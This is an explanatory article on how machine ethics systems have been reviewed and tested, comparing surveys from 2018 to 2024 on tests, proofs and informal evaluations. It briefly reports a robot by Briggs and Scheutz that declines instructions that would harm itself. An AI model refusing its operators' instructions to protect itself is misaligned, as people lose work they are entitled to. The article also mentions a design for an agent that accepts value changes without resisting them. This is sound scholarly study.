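# How Implemented Machine Ethics Systems Have Been Reviewed and Tested

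## What is a machine ethics system, and what would it mean to test one?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines whose own decisions take ethical considerations into account. The field, which draws on computer science and moral philosophy, is also called artificial morality, computational ethics or robot ethics. Some of the work is pure theory, but since the 1990s researchers have also written programs that advise on medical dilemmas or compare cases in engineering ethics, and have designed ethical controls for cars and military robots. An implemented system is a program or robot whose main purpose is ethical judgement or behaviour, or a design for one that is detailed enough to build.

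Machine ethics overlaps with the ethics of using AI, but they are different subjects. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) distinguishes what people do with their computers from what the machines themselves do. In one of its examples, Colin Allen drove from Texas to California and did not try to use a particular credit card until he was near the Pacific coast. When he tried to buy fuel with it, the card company's computer rated the attempt as suspicious, because it came almost 2,000 miles from his home with no purchases in between, and automatically flagged his account. Whether a company should let software block cards at all is a question about the use of AI, while machine ethics asks whether the software should weigh the trouble of a stranded driver before it blocks the card. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues, treats machine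 ethics as one part of the broader ethics of AI.

Allen and colleagues argue that careful design does not settle the question, because engineers often cannot predict how a complex system will act in a new situation. Hundreds of people may work on the system's parts without any one of them understanding how the whole will respond.

### Which machines count

The philosopher James Moor's 2009 article *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* sorts machines by how ethics enters into what they do. An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually safety, built into its design, like the device that warns pilots when their plane is close to the ground. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about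 many situations and work out what should be done, even where principles conflict. Moor's example is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. A *full ethical agent* can also make ethical judgements and has consciousness, intentionality and free will, the standard example being a normal adult human.

Moor recommends that research aim for explicit agents, since full agents may never exist and stopping at implicit ones would, in his view, mean being "content with too little". Reviewers also have a practical reason to focus on explicit agents. Engineers can test a ground-proximity alarm by checking whether it sounds at the set height. Testing a program that contains ethical premises and draws conclusions from them also requires judging whether the premises and conclusions are any good.

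*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), by computer scientists and philosophers at the University of Zürich, is the most detailed review of such programs. It included a paper only if the paper described a system explicitly sensitive to ethical variables, gave enough detail for someone to implement the system, and focused mainly on ethical behaviour. It excluded purely theoretical papers and those that mention ethics in passing while describing a machine built for another purpose.

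Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that he never defines an agent, and they use "ethical machine" instead. Much of the literature uses "artificial moral agent", a term that need not imply consciousness or responsibility. Allen and colleagues ask only for machines that act *as if* they were moral agents.

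### A patient refuses her medicine

Suppose a patient in a care home refuses the pills a robot brings her. An article in Yale Scientific uses a similar refusal to show that the robot's designers may not need an explicit agent. If the robot does little and they can foresee every situation it will meet, they can program the desired response to each one directly. They need something more than preset responses when they can no longer foresee the situations. *Artificial morality* (2005), by Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach, classifies the ways to provide this, and later reviewers have kept its scheme.

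In a *top-down* design, the programmers start from stated principles and translate them into code. They might program the robot to accept a competent adult's refusal unless the missed dose threatens serious harm, in which case it calls the nurse. The robot's behaviour is then predictable, but the programmers face the difficulty of turning "competent" and "serious" into quantities that a program can handle. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that such translation can lose or misrepresent what people know. The principle could also be a utilitarian one, on which the right action is the one that brings the greatest net pleasure to everyone affected. The robot would then estimate the patient's annoyance at another reminder and the discomfort that a missed dose might cause, and pick the option with the best total. The two principles can lead to different actions for the same patient. If a competent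 patient refuses a pill that would do her a little good, and reminders hardly irritate her, the utilitarian robot keeps reminding her, while the rule-following robot accepts her refusal.

A *bottom-up* design starts from examples. The programmers collect past refusals and describe each by its features, such as the drug, the illness, the hour and the number of reminders so far. They label each case with the response that a good nurse would have given, and train a neural network on the labeled cases. They could instead use reinforcement learning, letting the robot act and rewarding or punishing the results. Nobody writes down a rule, but the network may still learn a wrong one. If the sickest patients in the examples happened to refuse in the evening, the robot could learn to call the nurse based on the hour rather than on how sick the patient is. It may also fail on a drug that the examples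 did not include.

A *hybrid* design mixes the two. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, describe a real robot with this design in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*. They supplied three duties by hand: to see that the patient gets the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect her autonomy. A learning program then inferred a principle for balancing the duties from particular cases in which people had judged one decision to be ethically correct. Under this principle, the robot should challenge a patient's refusal to take the medicine whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare.

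The Andersons put this principle into Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. An overseer, typically a physician, enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that could result from missing it, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest expected benefit, and how long it would take the patient to lose that benefit. The robot uses these figures to calculate how far each duty is satisfied or violated, and the levels change over time. It reminds the patient once doing so is preferable, under the principle, to staying silent. It e-mails the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

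A system's place in the scheme depends partly on which part of it one examines. Tolmeijer and colleagues class the Andersons' 2006 program, which used learning, as a hybrid. They class EthEl, the Andersons' later eldercare program, as top-down, although it draws on the earlier work. The classification matters for testing because *Artificial morality* holds that different strategies call for different criteria of success. Testing a top-down robot means checking whether its code follows the principle faithfully and whether the principle is a good one. The main concern with a trained network is how it handles a patient unlike any in its training examples.

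### Judging an action and taking one

Some systems only judge actions. They take in a description, such as "the patient has refused insulin twice and the robot proposes to wait another hour", and return a verdict, either acceptable or unacceptable or a grade on a scale. Other systems choose among possible actions, such as waiting, reminding the patient or notifying the doctor. Some of these hand the chosen action to a human, and some carry it out. A system may also choose only by ruling out morally unacceptable actions. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that most papers dealt with choosing or acting and that about 15% dealt with judging alone. Other papers cover only the earlier step of deciding how to represent an ethical theory in code or which model to select.

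A tester can check a program that only makes ethical judgments by giving it written cases. A robot that also acts can fail in more ways. It may mistake a patient's "later" for "no", or reach the right decision too late, after the patient has fallen asleep. A good score on written cases is therefore weak evidence of how the robot will behave on the ward.

### Four kinds of evaluation

Tolmeijer and colleagues sort the evaluations they found in the literature into tests, proofs, informal evaluations and none.

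A *test* compares the system's output with a *ground truth*, the set of answers that the tester treats as correct. These answers can come from lay people, experts or the law. For the care robot, researchers might write up a hundred refusals and ask patients and their families, or a panel of medical ethicists, what the robot should do in each. They might also check the robot's responses against the law on consent to treatment. Suppose the robot matches the panel in ninety cases. The designers then know how often it agrees with those ethicists on those refusals, and they can examine the ten mismatches. They still don't know whether the ethicists were right. Each source of answers is open to objection. Majorities have approved of slavery, ethicists disagree with one another, and the law does not cover most questions of daily conduct, such as how many reminders are too many.

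A *proof* shows that the system meets a written specification. It can be done with a model checker, a program that checks everything a model of the system can do for violations. It can also be a logical proof, done by hand or with a theorem prover, that the right behaviour follows from given premises. The designers of the care robot could specify that it never notifies the doctor before it has reminded the patient at least once, and never stays silent once the expected harm has passed a set limit. A successful check would rule out every exception within the model, which testing a hundred cases cannot do. But the proof does not show that the specification is right. If the limit is too high, or the physician typed in the wrong figure for harm, the robot will fail the patient even though it meets the specification. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that the method presupposes a specification that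 is both correct and widely accepted. They add that many logicians regard model checking as part of building the system rather than evaluating it, so some papers use a model checker without mentioning it.

A system has *internal validity*, in the sense relevant to these proofs, when its conclusions follow consistently from its premises. *External validity* is the degree to which a result holds in the situations the system is meant for. A logic-based robot may be internally valid by construction, but Tolmeijer and colleagues insist that it still needs further evaluation to find out whether it acts as expected across different cases.

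*Informal evaluation* means showing how the system behaves without scoring it against an independent standard. One version uses example scenarios, in which the designers present one or a few cases. For example, a patient refuses an antibiotic, and the robot reminds her twice and then alerts the doctor. This shows that the program runs and gives a first idea of what it does, but not how it would treat other patients. In another version, called face validity, the designers report that the results of a few trials were reasonable or as expected. Tolmeijer and colleagues remark that it is often unclear what this means. When the people who built the robot also choose the scenarios and judge the output, the procedure is called *author inspection*, and it is unlikely to reveal flaws they did not think of. Tolmeijer and colleagues allow that informal evaluation may be justified where the aim is mainly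 to build theory, or because proper testing is so hard.

The last category, *none*, holds the papers in which the reviewers could find no evaluation. A care robot described in such a paper might be excellent, but a reader would have no way to tell. Over half of the papers they classified had either an informal evaluation or none.

Moor proposes another kind of evidence: the robot's own justifications for its decisions. A robot's decisions can also be compared with human ones, he writes, but because people judge ethical decisions by "somewhat fuzzy standards", he expects the justifications to be more convincing. If a care robot alerts the doctor and can point to the hour at which the missed dose becomes dangerous, the nurse can check that reason. The scheme of Tolmeijer and colleagues has no separate category for justifications, but a panel grading them would presumably count as an expert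 test. Moor also distinguishes whether a robot is able to make a decision from whether it should be allowed to. A robot might be perfectly able to decide what someone should eat for her next meal, but she could still justifiably want to decide for herself.

### Why the right answer is hard to fix

Allen and colleagues write that engineers have no clear task specification for moral behaviour. They contrast this with chess programs, which are good if they win, and robotic vacuum cleaners, which are good if they clean the floor without human help. Similarly, anyone with a thermometer can check whether a thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature falls below the threshold. Classifying images is harder, but there is still a fact about whether a photograph shows a giraffe.

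Ethical machines usually have an ordinary job, such as looking after the elderly, and the aim is for them to do it morally. Tolmeijer and colleagues therefore think the

 difficulty lies in saying what counts as doing the job morally, rather than in the vagueness of "acting morally" as a purpose. Philosophers dispute whether objective, universal moral values exist, and those who believe in them readily admit that finding out what is permissible is a very different kind of problem from recognising a giraffe. It is also unclear what considerations should guide the choice of one standard over another. This makes it harder to decide what counts as an error. Designers know their classifier is wrong when it labels a giraffe as a horse, but if a care robot accepts a third refusal and the ethicist on the panel would have called the doctor, either the robot or the ethicist may be wrong.

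Tolmeijer and colleagues then caution against overstating the problem of evaluation. Runaway trolleys are very rare in ordinary life, and in many fields lay people and experts largely agree on what decent behaviour is, so the problem may have limited practical importance if designers keep their machines to everyday settings. In Scientific American, the Andersons go further. They hold that most ethicists would agree about what is permissible in many of the contexts where robots are likely to work, and that a machine should not decide on its own where there is no such agreement. Tolmeijer and colleagues object to this second claim because a decision not to act also has a moral side, as when a robot withdraws because experts disagree and leaves a patient without her medicine.

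The appeal to everyday agreement is plausible, but neither text supports it with a count of cases. For the care robot, it seems right in extreme cases. Hardly anyone would call a doctor over a refused vitamin pill or stay silent while a confused patient went without insulin. A tester can score those cases with confidence, but a very crude rule would pass them too. Telling a good design from a crude one requires cases in between, such as a lucid but deeply depressed patient refusing her antidepressant for the third day running.

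## What did the two reviews of 2020 find about how systems were tested?

Two reviews of implemented systems came out in 2020. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched the literature systematically and classified 49 papers, partly by how the authors had evaluated their systems. Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* compared ten systems in more detail. The reviewers agree that evaluation was weak across the field, but they often disagree about individual systems, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general finding.

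### How Tolmeijer and colleagues chose their papers

They looked for papers from any year containing the word "implementation" and at least one of seven names for the field, such as "machine ethics", "roboethics" or "artificial moral agents". Eight databases returned 706 results in total, presumably with many duplicates, and over two thirds of the results came from Springer Link and Scopus. Thirty-seven papers met the criteria.

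The reviewers then searched by hand, checking related work and other publications by the same first authors, and repeated this for each new paper until they found nothing more that qualified. They also used as starting points 29 promising papers that had failed at least one criterion. The manual search added 12 papers, bringing the total to 49, which by their count describe 48 machines. The papers date from 1994 to 2018. An ethical program described under another name, such as "value alignment", would appear only if one of the other papers led the reviewers to it. The reviewers accept that they may have missed a few important papers.

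The selection rules affect what the counts mean, because a detailed design qualified even if nobody had built it. For example, Christopher Cloos proposed Utilibot in 2005 as a household robot that would choose the action with the highest expected utility. Tolmeijer and colleagues write that the description seems to be a realistic thought experiment, and they list no evaluation for it, apparently because there was no robot to test.

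When an author had described similar systems in several papers, the reviewers kept only the most comprehensive paper. If a team presented its system at length in one paper and tested it in another, the test might not be counted. The figures therefore count papers and reflect systems only indirectly. The reviewers also excluded books, theses, unpublished work, and programs that explore ethics by behaving badly, such as a program that lies.

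Two computer scientists classified the evaluations and the technical features. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the ethical theories, which the reviewers considered the most disputable part. Both groups discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus, except on the ethical theories in four papers, which they labelled "ambiguous". The reviewers do not report how often they agreed before these discussions.

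They also sent a preprint to 45 authors whose systems they had classified. Of the 18 who replied, six agreed with the classification and 12 proposed changes or extra citations, most of them minor. The reviewers then changed six features across four papers. If the papers by the 27 authors who didn't reply contained errors at the same rate, about six more papers would need correcting.

### About half had no test or proof

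In their text, Tolmeijer and colleagues report that over half of the authors provided only an informal evaluation or none. They add that the rest divided about evenly between tests and proofs. Anyone can check these statements against the table in which they classify each paper. It has 50 entries, because a 2004 paper by the Andersons and Chris Armen describes two programs, called Jeremy and W.D. Counting the entries one by one gives these totals:

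| Design | Test | Proof | Test and proof | Informal | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 8 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 30 |
| Bottom-up | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Hybrid | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| All | 15 | 9 | 1 | 14 | 11 | 50 |

Half of the entries, 25 of 50, have an informal evaluation or none. The share is slightly under half when counted by paper (24 of 49), because Jeremy and W.D., neither of which had an evaluation, share a paper. Of the other 25 entries, 15 have only a test, nine have only a proof, and one has both. The entry with both is a system by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues that learns from people's choices how a self-driving car should act in a dilemma.

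The reviewers may have written the text before they corrected some of the classifications. They write that hybrid designs make up a little less than 25% of the total, but the table has 13 of 50, or 26%. One of the 13 is Silicon Coppélia, a medical program that their appendix describes as top-down. Moving it to that category would lower the hybrid share to 24%. Such differences are small, but the count of systems without a formal evaluation is exactly half, so reclassifying a single system could change whether they are a majority, and the evidence supports only "about half".

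Among the 14 informal evaluations, 11 consist of example scenarios and three of a report that the results looked reasonable.

Testing did not become more common over time. Six of the 17 entries up to 2009 have a test, compared with ten of the 33 from 2010 onwards. Proofs, however, increased from two to eight. The 16 tests come from fewer than 16 research groups, because the Andersons account for two, Bruce McLaren wrote one paper alone and co-wrote another, and Alan Winfield co-wrote two.

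According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, almost three in four papers were not tied to any domain. This matches the table, where only 13 of the 50 entries name one, and eight of those concern medicine or home care. Tests were much more common among entries with a domain (8 of 13) than among the rest (8 of 37). None of the nine entries with only a proof names a domain.

A narrow domain gives a tester ready-made cases and people qualified to judge them. McLaren's program SIROCCO, for example, drew on cases that the National Society of Professional Engineers had already decided. But researchers might also choose a narrow domain because they already plan to test their system. There are too few entries to separate the two explanations.

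### What the tests compared the systems with

Six tests used the judgements of lay people as ground truth, and five used those of experts. One test, of Gregory Reed and colleagues' model of military decisions, used both. The remaining four used what the reviewers call "laws".

The name of this last category is misleading. In defining it, Tolmeijer and colleagues discuss legislation, the laws of war and a code of ethics for engineers. Yet according to their summaries, two of the four systems are robots that follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics or very similar rules. A third is CareBot, a simulated care robot whose designers suggest constraining it with rules such as certain Kantian principles. Only the fourth, an automated car, clearly involves traffic law.

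If researchers build Asimov's laws into a robot and then check whether it obeys them, they learn whether the robot works as designed, but not whether the laws are good. Getting it to work as designed can still be hard when it has to move and react in time. If a real test requires ground truth from outside the project, at most 14 of the 50 entries have one.

The classification also leaves out how good each test was, what its results were, and who designed it. A trial on five cases counts the same as a trial on five hundred. The Andersons evaluated GenEth, their program that derives ethical principles from particular cases, with an "Ethical Turing Test" they had devised themselves. The program passes if it performs as an ethical expert would. This test is more demanding than showing a few examples, but it is not independent.

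### How much the user had to do

About 27% of the systems processed their input automatically. For the others, a person had to prepare each case before the program could start. W.D. is an extreme example. It applies the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory that people have several duties which can outweigh one another, and it selects the action with the highest weighted sum of satisfied duties. But the user has to enter how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty. A nurse who wants to know whether to wake a patient for her medicine must first decide how seriously this would violate the patient's autonomy and how much good the medicine would do, so the nurse makes most of the moral judgement herself.

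This limits what a good test result can show. If a program agrees with a panel of ethicists on prepared cases, the agreement may be partly due to the person who prepared them. It also doesn't show whether a robot could pick out the relevant facts on a ward, where nobody labels them.

Nearly 35% of the systems explained their output. Testers of the rest could not use the machine's own reasons for its decision, the kind of evidence Moor finds most convincing. Fewer than 17% of the systems let users give feedback on the output.

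Authors also rarely supplied their code. Most papers specified the idea, but few gave details of the implementation. Tolmeijer and colleagues consider this "quite undesirable" because it makes systems harder to reproduce and extend. It also makes a missing evaluation hard to add later, since an outsider who doubts a program's example scenarios must rebuild the program before trying others.

### Nallur's ten systems

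Vivek Nallur, a computer scientist at University College Dublin, wanted to cover the range of ethical theories and techniques. He does not describe a search procedure, and the ten systems he compares date only from 2015 to 2019, so percentages from this sample are weak evidence about the field as a whole. His review is useful because he describes each system in more detail and asks different questions about it.

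Three of the ten are robots for work around people:

- The Andersons' eldercare robot of 2019 ranks actions by duties, using cases that ethicists have judged.
- Shim and Arkin's robot mediates between patients with Parkinson's disease and their carers, and intervenes if, for example, the patient starts yelling.
- Vanderelst and Winfield's humanoid robot predicts the results of its planned actions and changes its goals if they would break one of Asimov's laws.

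The other seven are software or designs for software:

- Lindner and colleagues' HERA represents actions and their consequences as a graph, and checks whether a given ethical principle permits an action.
- Dennis and colleagues' planner for unmanned aircraft chooses the least unethical plan when every available plan violates some principle.
- Abel and colleagues' program learns what is ethical from rewards.
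- Cointe and colleagues' software agents judge their own conduct and one another's.
- Berreby and colleagues' logic program traces what caused an outcome.
- Serramia and colleagues' method selects the best set of norms for a group of agents.
- Armstrong's design is for an agent that can change its values without resisting the change or seeking it out.

Nallur compares the systems on seven axes, two of which concern evaluation. One is whether a system had a *user study*, by which he means evaluation in actual human environments. The other is whether it had a *simulation*, which he recommends as a cheaper first check. The remaining five are how the system represents actions, how it represents ethical values or rules, whether it considers one agent or several, whether it continues to learn, and whether other people can download it.

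Nallur marks three of the ten systems as having a user study: the eldercare robot, the Parkinson's mediator and HERA. Five had a simulation, including two of those three, and four had neither. Only Armstrong's agent continues to learn. Nallur marks six systems as open, but his appendix gives web addresses for just four. He could not find the code for Vanderelst and Winfield's robot or for Cointe's agents. Tolmeijer and colleagues report that Cointe's paper links to code, so the link may have stopped working.

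Nallur concludes that no attempt to build ethics into machines has produced a result that is "satisfactorily robust in multiple situations or is immune to designer-bias". He bases this on how each technique works. Robustness is not one of his axes, and he did not measure it.

Programmers who write rules have to decide in advance which ones to include, so the machine may have no rule that applies when something unforeseen happens. A learning program does not need fixed ethical rules, but somebody still has to design the ethical utility function that it learns. HERA needs a person to write a causal model of the situation, and it cannot revise that model when it gets new information. Model checking assumes that the designers have foreseen the context in which the system operates. It can also be slow. Dennis and colleagues took four days to verify four properties of their aircraft's software,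 so they could not repeat the check in flight whenever circumstances changed. Nallur points out that one small slip in the code of Vanderelst and Winfield's robot could completely reverse its priorities.

These are good reasons to doubt that the systems would cope with unfamiliar situations, but they are not observed failures. Immunity to designer bias is also very hard to achieve, because anyone who chooses an ethical standard brings some bias to the choice. Bias can also affect the tests. Nallur lists four dilemmas that researchers commonly use to validate their systems, and acknowledges that the selection may reflect the biases of the technologists who use them. His evidence supports the weaker conclusion that nobody had shown any of these systems to be robust.

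### Where the reviewers disagree

Nine of Nallur's ten systems, all but Serramia's method for selecting norms, have a counterpart in the table by Tolmeijer and colleagues. The two reference lists give the same paper for five of the nine, and the authors, year and description match for two more. The reviewers classified different papers for the remaining two. Tolmeijer and colleagues used a 2017 paper by Berreby where Nallur used one from 2018, and they used the paper that introduced GenEth where Nallur used the later one about the eldercare robot.

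| System | Same paper? | Tolmeijer and colleagues | Nallur: user study | Nallur: simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindner's HERA | Yes | None | Yes | Yes |
| Dennis's aircraft planner | Yes | Proof | No | No |
| Armstrong's value-changing agent | Yes | Proof | No | No |
| Cointe's judging agents | Yes | Informal | No | No |
| Abel's learning program | Yes | Informal | No | Yes |
| Vanderelst and Winfield's robot | Probably | Test (laws) | No | Yes |
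| Shim and Arkin's mediator | Probably | Test (lay people) | Yes | No |
| Berreby's causal logic | No | Informal | No | Yes |
| The Andersons' GenEth and eldercare robot | No | Test (experts) | Yes | Yes |

The reviews disagree over Dennis and Armstrong because none of Nallur's axes covers proofs. He describes Dennis's model checking at some length and mentions it in his comparison, under the representation of ethics, but he enters "No" in both evaluation columns. Someone who read only those two columns would think that the planner had not been evaluated, although its designers had verified parts of it mathematically. If proofs count, the number of Nallur's systems without any evaluation falls from four to two.

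Tolmeijer and colleagues put the papers by Abel and Cointe in the informal category, but Nallur credits only Abel with a simulation. Abel and colleagues tried their program on two moral dilemmas. Perhaps Nallur counted this because the program acted in a simulated environment, while Cointe's agents only worked through an example. He does not explain what he counts as a simulation. He also credits Vanderelst and Winfield with one, although he says they ran their experiments on a physical robot. "Simulation" in his table may therefore include any staged trial, or in this case it may refer to the predictions that the robot makes internally before it acts.

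HERA is the hardest case to explain, because one review lists no evaluation and the other lists two kinds, though both cite the same paper. Nallur labels that paper "2017b" but lists no other paper by Lindner from that year. An earlier draft may have cited a second paper, and some of his information may come from it. He may also have counted demonstrations of IMMANUEL, an interactive robotic head and upper body that runs HERA. These are guesses, and one of the reviewers may simply have made a mistake.

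If we count a test or a proof as a formal evaluation in one review, and a user study or simulation in the other, the reviewers agree on whether there was a formal evaluation for only three of the seven systems whose papers match or probably match. If we don't count proofs, they agree on five. Also counting informal evaluations doesn't raise that number, because the reviewers then agree on Abel but disagree on Cointe. Five of seven is fairly low agreement for what looks like a simple factual question.

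Still, most of the disagreement is about definitions, and it would change the totals of Tolmeijer and colleagues only slightly. If HERA did have a user study, the number of entries without a test or proof would fall from 25 to 24. Other borderline cases would not change that number. For instance, Tolmeijer and colleagues list no evaluation for Howard and Muntean's neural-network system, although they write that it was given a "test run". Moving it to the informal category would leave the total at 25. Only several errors in the same direction would overturn the finding that a large part of the field lacked a test or a proof. A single error would change Nallur's figures more, because each system is a tenth of his sample.

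### Bauer's reply to Nallur

In *Expanding Nallur's Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a commentary on Nallur's review, the philosopher William Bauer disputes the review's classification of Asimov's laws as consequentialist. A consequentialist rule judges an action by its outcome. Bauer argues that the laws are deontological because they impose duties. They forbid a robot to injure a human being, for example, rather than requiring it to maximise human happiness.

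His objection also applies to Tolmeijer and colleagues, who call Vanderelst and Winfield's robot an uncontroversial example of a consequentialist system. Both views have some merit. The robot's designers gave it rules that look like duties, but it follows them by predicting outcomes and assigning a large negative value to any that break a rule. Bauer remarks that ethical theory and implementation technique are not always separate. Even a classification on which both reviews agree can therefore depend on whether the reviewers were considering the system's rules or its calculation.

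Bauer adds approaches that Nallur left out. One is two-level utilitarianism, in which a machine follows everyday rules and calculates the effects on happiness only when the rules give no answer. Another applies John Rawls's theory of justice to self-driving cars, which would choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. A third is Howard and Muntean's proposal for machines that learn virtuous behaviour from examples. Bauer offers no test results for these approaches, and he notes that one version of the utilitarian design may be impossible to implement fully with current technology.

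Bauer suggests that machines need general ethical principles as well as domain-specific ones to be robust, since some will have to work in several domains. He also discusses Nallur's remark that a machine's ethics should survive competition with machines that have other standards. Researchers could build many machines on different theories, put them in the same environment and see which does best. But Bauer points out that the winner would depend on how people judge success. They could judge it by how consistently a machine respects rights, how many lives it saves, or how well it matches expert intuitions or public opinion. For example, a care robot that accepted every competent patient's refusal might rank first for respecting rights but last for saving lives.

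## Did the other reviews, earlier and later, find the same?

Other researchers surveyed the field shortly before the two reviews of 2020 and a few years after them. None of them thought the field evaluated its systems well. But the earlier surveys discuss evaluation only briefly, and one of the later ones relies partly on papers that Tolmeijer and colleagues had already counted.

### The surveys of 2018 and 2019

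Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed techniques for making software take ethics into account. They drew on four leading AI conferences and well-known journals, but do not say how they chose the papers. Their main table lists 20 works: three on exploring dilemmas, eight on how a single program can decide, five on collective decisions, and four on programs that influence people. Some of the 20 are not systems, and one is an argument that machines need rules for changing their social rules.

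The survey has no section on evaluation, so a reader cannot tell which of the systems anyone had tested. Yu and colleagues do mention weaknesses that matter for testing. They write that Cointe's software agents, which judge their own and one another's conduct, have no measure of how far an action falls short of being right. If one care robot built this way sent a needless reminder and another left a patient without insulin, the designers could not tell from the robots' own judgments which mistake was worse.

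Another example is MoralDM, a program by Morteza Dehghani and colleagues that applies established moral rules and compares each new dilemma with similar ones people have already resolved. Yu and colleagues expect searching every past case to become unworkable as cases accumulate. Good results with a handful of cases would therefore not show that the program would work with thousands. A later version narrows the search to make it more efficient.

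They also warn that people may exploit a machine whose ethics they know. In their example, a child disables an autonomous gun by spraying paint over its sensors. The gun does not shoot, because children are generally noncombatants and spray paint is not generally considered a lethal weapon. A fixed set of scenarios could easily miss such failures, because the people in it do not change their behaviour to exploit the machine.

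*Machine ethics* (Winfield, Michael and colleagues, 2019) introduces a special issue of the engineering journal *Proceedings of the IEEE*. It does not describe a literature search, and a university repository lists it as not peer reviewed. Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots. Tolmeijer and colleagues covered 49 papers, but they also included software and untested designs.

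Three of the five are already familiar: the Andersons' GenEth, Winfield and colleagues' Asimov-style robots, and Shim and Arkin's robot mediator. The fourth, by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, is a robot that guards a prisoner of war and has to choose whether to answer an attack with violence. The fifth, by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, is a robot that declines an instruction if it works out that obeying would harm itself. Winfield and colleagues admit that this robot may be better described as an implicit ethical agent, because it avoids bad outcomes only for itself.

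They described all five as having "very limited ethics in constrained laboratory settings", and knew of no explicit ethical agent in real-world use. The mediator shows how constrained the settings were. It could sense how loudly the patient spoke, whether he stood up to leave, and whether the adviser had asked him to take some medicine. Its designers tried it in four scenarios, in which the patient yelled, stayed quiet, tried to leave, or was about to get a medicine that had caused a reaction before. This was a real experiment, but it left out much else that can go wrong between a patient and the people looking after him.

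Critics have objected that such robots are merely safer than usual and should not be called ethical. Winfield and colleagues reply with the case of a distracted child about to walk into a hole in the pavement. Someone who stops her keeps her safe and also acts morally, because the act expresses care for her. They concede that robots have no intentions, but argue that an ethical robot embodies the good intentions of its designers.

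This reply would also make a railing around the hole ethical in the same sense as the robot, because whoever puts up the railing also acts out of care for others. They accept a more defensible claim from a moral philosopher they quote, that the robots can take into account one kind of moral consideration, namely consequences. This does not imply that a robot would choose the right action once everything else that matters is considered.

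Their figures are hard to combine with other reviewers' because they take the terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" from Allen and colleagues but swap the meanings. They count four of the five robots as bottom-up, while most reviewers would call those four top-down.

### Reinforcement learning since 2020

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews systems that use reinforcement learning, which earlier reviewers had mostly left out. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards or penalties for what it does. By trial and error, it learns a way of choosing actions, called a policy, that earns as much reward as possible.

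The reviewers searched seven databases for "reinforcement learning" together with any of eight names for the field, such as "machine ethics" or "value alignment". This gave 605 results, which they narrowed to papers published before 4 January 2024 that dealt with both subjects. They write in the introduction that 62 papers remained, but give 48 when they describe the selection. Their tables cite about 50 works, so 48 is probably more accurate. The number of papers per year rose from 2020 and was highest in 2023.

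Many designers add a reward for ethical behaviour to the reward for doing the job. Others treat ethics as a constraint, so the program may lose reward for behaving badly but gains none for behaving well. In a third approach, the program infers the rewards from an expert's demonstrations.

Vishwanath and colleagues sorted the settings in which researchers tried these systems:

| Setting | Papers | Examples |
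|---|---|---|
| Sharing resources | 7 | Foraging on a grid, with chances to share or steal; distributing water among communities |
| Forbidden or preferred states | 6 | A grid with forbidden squares; Tetris with human preferences about where colours go |
| Motion planning with conflicting goals or values | 10 | Pac-Man without eating ghosts; a path blocked by rubbish |
| Sophisticated simulations | 2 | A smart electricity grid; a financial market |
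| Other | 10 | Consent to medical treatment; a robot cook |

One paper appears in two rows, so the table covers 34 papers. The rest of the sample includes purely theoretical work and a few papers that the reviewers classify elsewhere as empirical.

Almost all of these are toy domains, simplified settings that leave out most of what a real one contains. The reviewers describe even the two "sophisticated" simulations as only moderately sophisticated. They also doubt that some settings involve ethics at all. A program that learns to keep off certain squares is much like any program trained to operate safely, and a robot cook that learns which meals its owner enjoys is learning someone's tastes rather than ethics.

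Different teams seldom used the same setting. The ten motion-planning papers appear to be the largest group, but they come from at most six teams, since four are by one team and two more share a first author. The team with four papers used its own "public civility game", in which rubbish blocks the way to the program's goal and the program has to learn to make a detour to a bin instead of throwing the rubbish at other agents. Two different teams did share a setting, the version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts counts as unethical.

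Vishwanath and colleagues found that only the resource-sharing examples had caught on in the literature. Researchers measured success in these examples by whether the community could support all its members. This is close to a shared measure, but the scores cannot be compared directly because keeping foragers alive on a grid is such a different task from keeping several communities supplied with water.

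Because there were few common tests, researchers usually compared their system with a baseline that didn't try to represent ethics. For instance, they might train one Pac-Man player to maximise its score and another that also loses points for eating ghosts. If the second eats fewer ghosts, the training has worked, and the difference in game score shows how many points it gave up by sparing them. But nearly any method that penalises eating ghosts should lead a player to eat fewer than one with no reason to spare them, so the comparison doesn't show someone choosing between two ethical designs which is better.

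It is also circular to reward a program for using the bin and then count how often it does so, like checking a robot against the Asimov-style laws built into it. Vishwanath and colleagues think the field should move on from such demonstrations, accept that existing techniques can produce a good deal of ethical behaviour, and concentrate on how to represent ethics in the rewards and constraints.

Most of the papers did not state which ethical theory they used, so the reviewers had to infer it. They counted a system as deontological if it encoded rules or norms. If a paper mentioned no such rules, they generally counted its system as consequentialist, although they also had categories for virtues and for the values of human experts. These inferences are uncertain, as the four papers on the public civility game show. The reviewers classified two as deontological and two as consequentialist.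 The team that wrote them may have changed its method between papers, but a classification that separates such similar work should not be relied on heavily.

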